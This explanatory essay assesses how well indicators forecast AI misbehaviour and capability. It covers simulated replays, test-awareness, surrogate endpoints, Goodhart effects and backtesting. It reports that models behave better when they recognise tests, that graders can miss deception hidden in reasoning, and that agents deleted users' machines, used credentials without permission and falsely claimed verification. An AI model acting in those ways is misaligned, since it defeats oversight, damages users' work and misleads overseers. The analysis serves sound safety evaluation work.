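To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. If the simulation were faithful, the rates of misbehavior would match those in actual use, apart from chance. For the worst forecasts, most of the error appeared in this comparison, so most of it came from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference in how they generated the replies, and they have since fixed it.

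A stable bias of this kind can be removed by comparing two simulations. If the simulation understates the old and new models' rates by the same factor, the forecast should be

new rate = old actual rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulation predicted a rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 56.0. Multiplying the original GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio (56.0 / 37.6) raises it to 54, much closer to the actual 63. Across the nine behaviours with the necessary published data, this correction lowers the median error from 1.5 to about 1.25, but it improves only four of the nine forecasts and makes four others worse.

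OpenAI now compares simulations in this way. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and no calculator hacking. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This is only one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

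### Test prompts unlike real use

Developers often test models on prompts that have caused problems before. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real user messages of this kind, and GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies to 21% of those in the harassment category. In ordinary use the rate was 0.063%, about 330 times lower. For sexual content, the rate in ordinary use was about 60 times lower than in the test, so no single factor converts test rates to rates in ordinary use for both categories.

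Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each behaviour, relating the test results of three earlier models to their real rates. Three points are very few, and sometimes the test results are uninformative. For example, none of the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed a Challenging Prompt about extremism, but the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction for 7 and the simulation for 12.

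Outside researchers who can't see private conversations can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. The average error was 2.4×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors with the public data were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with using tools or doing long tasks as for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight types of misalignment, which include those six, but it makes sense that old chats are a poor guide to how agents behave.

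### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test will fail less often in testing than in use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it classifies as real use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.28%. If its successor recognises 95% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.145%. The new model looks nearly twice as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. This error grows as models get better at recognising tests, so a line fitted to older models can't correct for it.

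Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. OpenAI puts the figure for replayed conversations at 5.1%. Recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but the model also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use.

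A forecast could closely match the measured outcome even if both undercount misbehaviour, because the same grader labels both. The grader often relies on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. If that reasoning did not reveal the model's intent, the grader could miss the same deception before and after release.

### Changed tools, permissions and safeguards

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites, and giving an untested model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which tests customer service agents, substitutes imitations for tools that change anything, and acknowledges that this leaves side effects and lasting changes to data untested.

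OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested the imitation on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they gave the imitating model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

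Better imitation does not help with tools or permissions that did not exist when users wrote the old messages. People who are given an agent that can manage their files will ask it to do things that no earlier conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method can handle such a sudden change.

Safeguards added around the model also affect how often users see violations. OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would violate its harassment policy, but that figure was for the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate with other safeguards in place. If a filter blocked 90% of those replies, users would see 5.6 violations per 100,000 replies instead of 56. Anyone who compared the forecast with that lower rate would wrongly conclude that the forecast was ten times too high.

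Rates also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. They scored their GPT-5.4 forecasts on the second and third weeks after release, so the forecasts may be less accurate for later months.

### Did test scores point to the agent incidents of 2026?

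OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes three incidents involving agents used by its own staff. One agent deleted three virtual machines that the user had not named, possibly destroying unsaved work. Another used login credentials without permission, and a third falsely claimed to have verified a research result.

The card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, had included a simulation of internal use, in which the rate of severe misbehaviour (behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to) was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took this as evidence of a low propensity for severe misalignment. Even at that rate, a million agent sessions would still produce about 100 cases.

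For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. The score on a separate test of whether agents avoid overwriting users' changes also fell, from 0.88 to 0.83. These results agree in direction with the incidents. But OpenAI published the prediction and the observed increase together, and some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed its severity scale between the two cards, so the 0.01% is not directly comparable with the later results. It does not compare the frequency of the three kinds of incident with any rate it published beforehand.

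## When can a forecast from one indicator be trusted?

A forecast from one indicator deserves trust when six conditions hold, and a high correlation in past data does not establish them:

- The link between indicator and outcome is the same for the new case as for the old ones.
- Both numbers describe the same system.
- The new value lies within the range already observed.
- The method of measurement has not changed, or the forecaster has corrected for the change.
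- Nobody is optimising the indicator itself.
- The past cases are numerous and independent enough.

Medical researchers have studied for decades how stable the link is between an early indicator and a later outcome, because they often judge a drug by a laboratory measurement instead of waiting to see which patients fall ill or die.

### A correlate that misled doctors

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Using one makes trials smaller and shorter, but it can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

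*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with ventricular arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heartbeat, have almost four times the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the arrhythmia, and the US drug regulator approved them for patients with severe forms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

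The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and whose arrhythmia the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Later results showed a higher risk with moricizine too.

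The original correlation was real, but a patient whose heartbeat is regular because of a drug differs from one whose heartbeat was already regular. Fleming and DeMets think the most likely general explanation for such failures is that a treatment also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement that gives a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome at all. (This is the Ross Prentice who had introduced regression calibration seven years earlier.) The main requirement is

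risk of outcome, given surrogate and treatment = risk of outcome, given surrogate

A forecast from one early indicator, or surrogate, can be trusted only if three conditions hold. First, once the surrogate is known, the treatment must give no further information about the risk. Second, the surrogate must predict the outcome. Third, the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out in the average risk. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome shows only that the second condition holds.

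Even a perfect correlation between a surrogate and an outcome is not enough to make a forecast trustworthy. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this using a different straight-line relationship for treated and untreated patients. Suppose a harm equals the surrogate in untreated patients and twice the surrogate in treated ones. The correlation is 1 within each group, but if the treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, the average harm rises from 10 to 16. Something similar can happen when a surrogate counts mild and serious cases together. In a trial of finasteride, fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but more of their cancers were high-grade. An AI developer could likewise reduce a system's faults by 20% while doubling the share that are dangerous, which would raise the number of dangerous faults by 60%.

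Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measurements that meet the criterion. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criterion conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### What carries over to forecasting

Much of this theory concerns only the effects of interventions. A doctor can use arrhythmia to predict deaths among untreated patients even if the arrhythmia doesn't cause the deaths, and a capability score can predict time horizons without causing them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment raises a surrogate that on average improves the outcome, but still makes the outcome worse. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a technique that raises benchmark scores will also lengthen the time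 horizon, but not to an outsider who only wants to predict the next horizon.

Prentice's equation applies to AI forecasts if we replace the treatment with the new case's group, such as a model generation, a developer or a training method. The equation then requires that the group not change the expected outcome once we know the score. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a line fitted to models that mostly learned by predicting text may not hold for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

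A forecaster can check this by adding the group to the regression:

log₂ horizon = a + b × score + c × group

where the group is 0 for the older generation and 1 for the newer. If the link is stable, c should be near zero. (Adding the product of score and group tests whether the slope has changed as well.) The check is weak in small samples. With ten models per generation, equal average scores and a scatter of half a doubling, the 95% interval for c is about ±0.5 doublings, so the horizons could have shifted by a factor of 1.4 without the forecaster noticing.

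For monthly counts, a forecaster can look for sudden changes in level in both series. Abraham and colleagues found three such changes in the self-driving incidents of the AI Incident Database and five in California's collision records, but only two of the dates matched.

### The system, the range, the method and the number of cases

A forecaster should record the version, date, tools and safeguards behind each number to confirm that both describe the same system. For a deployed product, the forecaster should also record where it was used and by whom.

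The usual prediction interval is a poor safeguard outside the observed range because it assumes that the line stays straight. For a new score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of 14 old ones, the interval is only about 20% wider than for a score at the mean. A better check is to refit the line without the most capable quarter of the models and see how well it predicts them. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend plotting task difficulty against human time, to see whether equal steps along the scale mean the same thing everywhere.

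A change in measurement method can change a forecast even when the systems stay the same. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises a one-year forecast by a factor of 1.7. The best correction is to measure a range of old systems with both methods and fit a line that converts one scale to the other. A constant correction would not have worked for METR, because the new suite lowered some horizons and raised others.

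Some changes in how an indicator is scored are harmless if the forecaster notices them. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's first chart of its internal index accidentally gave the fixed score of 130 to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. This mistake doesn't affect forecasts from a line fitted to that chart alone, but it does distort a line fitted to scores from both that chart and the corrected one.

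Companies can report incidents in different ways, and their methods can change over time. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies subject to the federal crash-reporting order don't all have the same access to crash information, and that several reports may describe the same crash.

A forecast based on fewer past cases has a wider interval. In the middle of the data, a 95% prediction interval extends 3.5 residual standard deviations either side with five cases, 2.6 with eight and 2.2 with 20. Related cases add less information than independent ones. For example, 24 models might come from six developers, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between the residuals of models from the same developer. For estimating an average, they provide about as much information as ten independent models, since 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 9.6. Leaving out one developer at a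 time, rather than one model, shows whether the fitted line depends on a single company.

### When people optimise the indicator

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

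A developer can raise a benchmark score by making the model more capable or by exploiting anything else the score rewards, such as familiarity with the questions or the judges' preferences. A trend line fitted to past models reflects their mix of the two. If developers start to rely more on exploits, scores will rise faster than the outcome being forecast, and the forecasts will be too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers had tested private variants of their models on the voting site Chatbot Arena, and that the site left comparisons involving those variants out of the data it released. Meta had the most private variants, but the paper's data covered a limited period that coincided with the launch of Meta's Llama 4 models.

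Publishing only the best of many variants inflates the rating, just as publishing only the best of several test runs does. Collecting more votes on the chosen variant would remove the inflation due to luck. But if the developer has tuned the model to please voters, the higher rating will persist however many people vote, and it will still be weak evidence of how well the model does long tasks.

The damage depends on how large the gap between score and capability can become. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of overoptimisation in which the gap has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large gaps are more common than a bell curve would imply. A simpler example shows why rare, large gaps are dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the models in the group used earlier, which has a true standard deviation of 4 points and an error of 2, have seen the test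 answers, and that this adds 15 points to their scores.

A model that scores 10 points above the average for uncontaminated models has an expected true lead of 7.3 points. A model that scores 16 points above it has an expected true lead of 2.5 points, because there is an 86% chance that it was trained on the answers. The forecast should therefore be lower for the higher score, which a straight line with a positive slope cannot produce.

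A forecaster can check for optimisation towards a public benchmark by comparing a model's gain on it with the model's gain on new or private questions of the same kind. A gap that widens from one generation to the next suggests optimisation, although it can also widen by chance if the private test is small.

### The conditions applied to two cases

The table applies the conditions to the forecast of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon from Anthropic's internal index, and to the use of the AI Incident Database as an indicator of California's self-driving collisions.

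| Condition | Mythos Preview forecast | California comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stable link | Unknown: the 80% forecast was too high, but METR tested another version | No: the correlation was 0.123 and most breaks did not match |
| Same system | No: the score was for the launch version and the horizon for an earlier one | Partly: the database also covers other states and driver-assistance software |
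| Within range | No: the 50% forecast was 40 hours, and METR's longest task took 30 | Doubtful: driverless activity grew about a hundredfold |
| Same method | Only within one chart: Anthropic later cut the evaluations from 25 to 11 | No: entries in the database depended on press attention |
| Not optimised | Unclear: Anthropic ran the internal tests and published the scores itself | Probably: companies avoid bad press, but have little reason to target the database |
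| Enough independent cases | Doubtful: scores and horizons both rose with release date | Doubtful: 46 of the 85 months had no database incident |

### A backtest anyone can run

The conditions explain why a forecast might fail, but only a backtest shows how often it does. For time horizons and the ECI, the procedure is:

1. Define the outcome exactly, for example METR's first published 50% horizon for each new model, under a stated rule for runs in which the model cheated.
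2. Choose a data date and discard everything published later. Use the ECI scores as they stood on that date, or recalculate them from the benchmark results available then.
3. Fit the line. For each of the next few models, write down a central forecast and an 80% prediction interval as soon as its score is available.
4. Make the no-change and past-trend forecasts from the same data.
5. Move the data date forward to include the new results, and repeat.
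6. Measure each error in doublings, as the absolute value of log₂(forecast / result), and average the errors for each method.
7. Count how often the intervals contained the result.

The skill score used earlier for training runs is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's average error to the baseline's. A positive score means the indicator beat the baseline. Epoch AI's three forecasts of December 2025 have a skill of about −0.9 against a baseline of no change, but they cover only one season, and a useful backtest needs to cover many data dates.

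It takes even longer to establish whether forecast intervals contain the result as often as they should. Correct 80% intervals could easily contain the result in anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 independent forecasts. With only three forecasts, intervals that contain the result 68% of the time would still contain all three results almost a third of the time. In a short backtest, 80% intervals are therefore more useful than 95% ones, because misses are common enough to count.

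A forecaster can also achieve good coverage with uselessly wide intervals. The *interval score* penalises both width and misses. For an 80% interval it is

width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside

with both measured in doublings, and lower is better. If the result is 16 hours, an interval from 2 to 8 hours scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12, while one from 1 to 16 hours scores 4. If the result is 4 hours, the narrower interval wins by 2 to 4.

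When backtesting an incident forecast, the forecaster should predict a rate and multiply it by the exposure that actually followed, such as mileage. Otherwise a wrong guess about exposure would count as an error in the rate. For both capability and incident forecasts, a forecaster who keeps adjusting the method until the backtest looks good has optimised the backtest score, which is itself an indicator. The last few results should therefore stay out of the analysis until the method is final.

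### When a second indicator helps

A second indicator adds information if its errors differ from those of the first, or if it measures something else that affects the outcome. The table uses the earlier example, where a capability score has an error of 2 points, each true point corresponds to 0.20 doublings, and horizons would be off the line by 1 doubling even if the scores were perfect. The second indicator also has an error of 2 points, except in the last row, where it measures a separate skill perfectly.

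| Second indicator | Uncertainty in true lead | Typical forecast miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | 1.06 doublings |
| Capability score with independent errors | 1.3 points | 1.04 doublings |
| Capability score, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.6 points | 1.05 doublings |
| Capability score, errors correlated at 0.9 | 1.8 points | 1.06 doublings |
| Separate skill that explains half the remaining scatter | 1.8 points | 0.79 doublings |

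Adding a second general capability score barely improves the forecast here, even if its errors are independent of the first score's, because measurement error is not the main problem. A test of a skill that the first score doesn't measure, perhaps recovering from mistakes during a long task, could help much more.

Each extra indicator also adds estimation error, because the forecaster must estimate another slope. If the indicators and the residuals are normally distributed, a second indicator has to explain about 9% of the remaining variance to offset that error with 14 models, and about 20% with eight. The fairest test is to backtest the forecast with and without the extra indicator.

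Many indicators that seem separate share the same errors. Any benchmarks that both Anthropic's index and the ECI include would count twice in an average of the two. Averaging six scores from one launch announcement does not remove the bias introduced by the developer's choice of which results to report. News reports and internet searches about AI incidents both depend on press attention. Insurance claims are recorded through a different process, so they complement news reports better than searches do.

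Agreement between indicators is weak evidence unless their errors are independent. Disagreement can be more useful. If two capability scores on the same scale have independent standard errors of 2 points, they should differ by more than about 5.5 points for only 1 model in 20. A larger gap suggests a version change, selective reporting or contaminated training data. The forecaster should look for the cause before averaging the scores.
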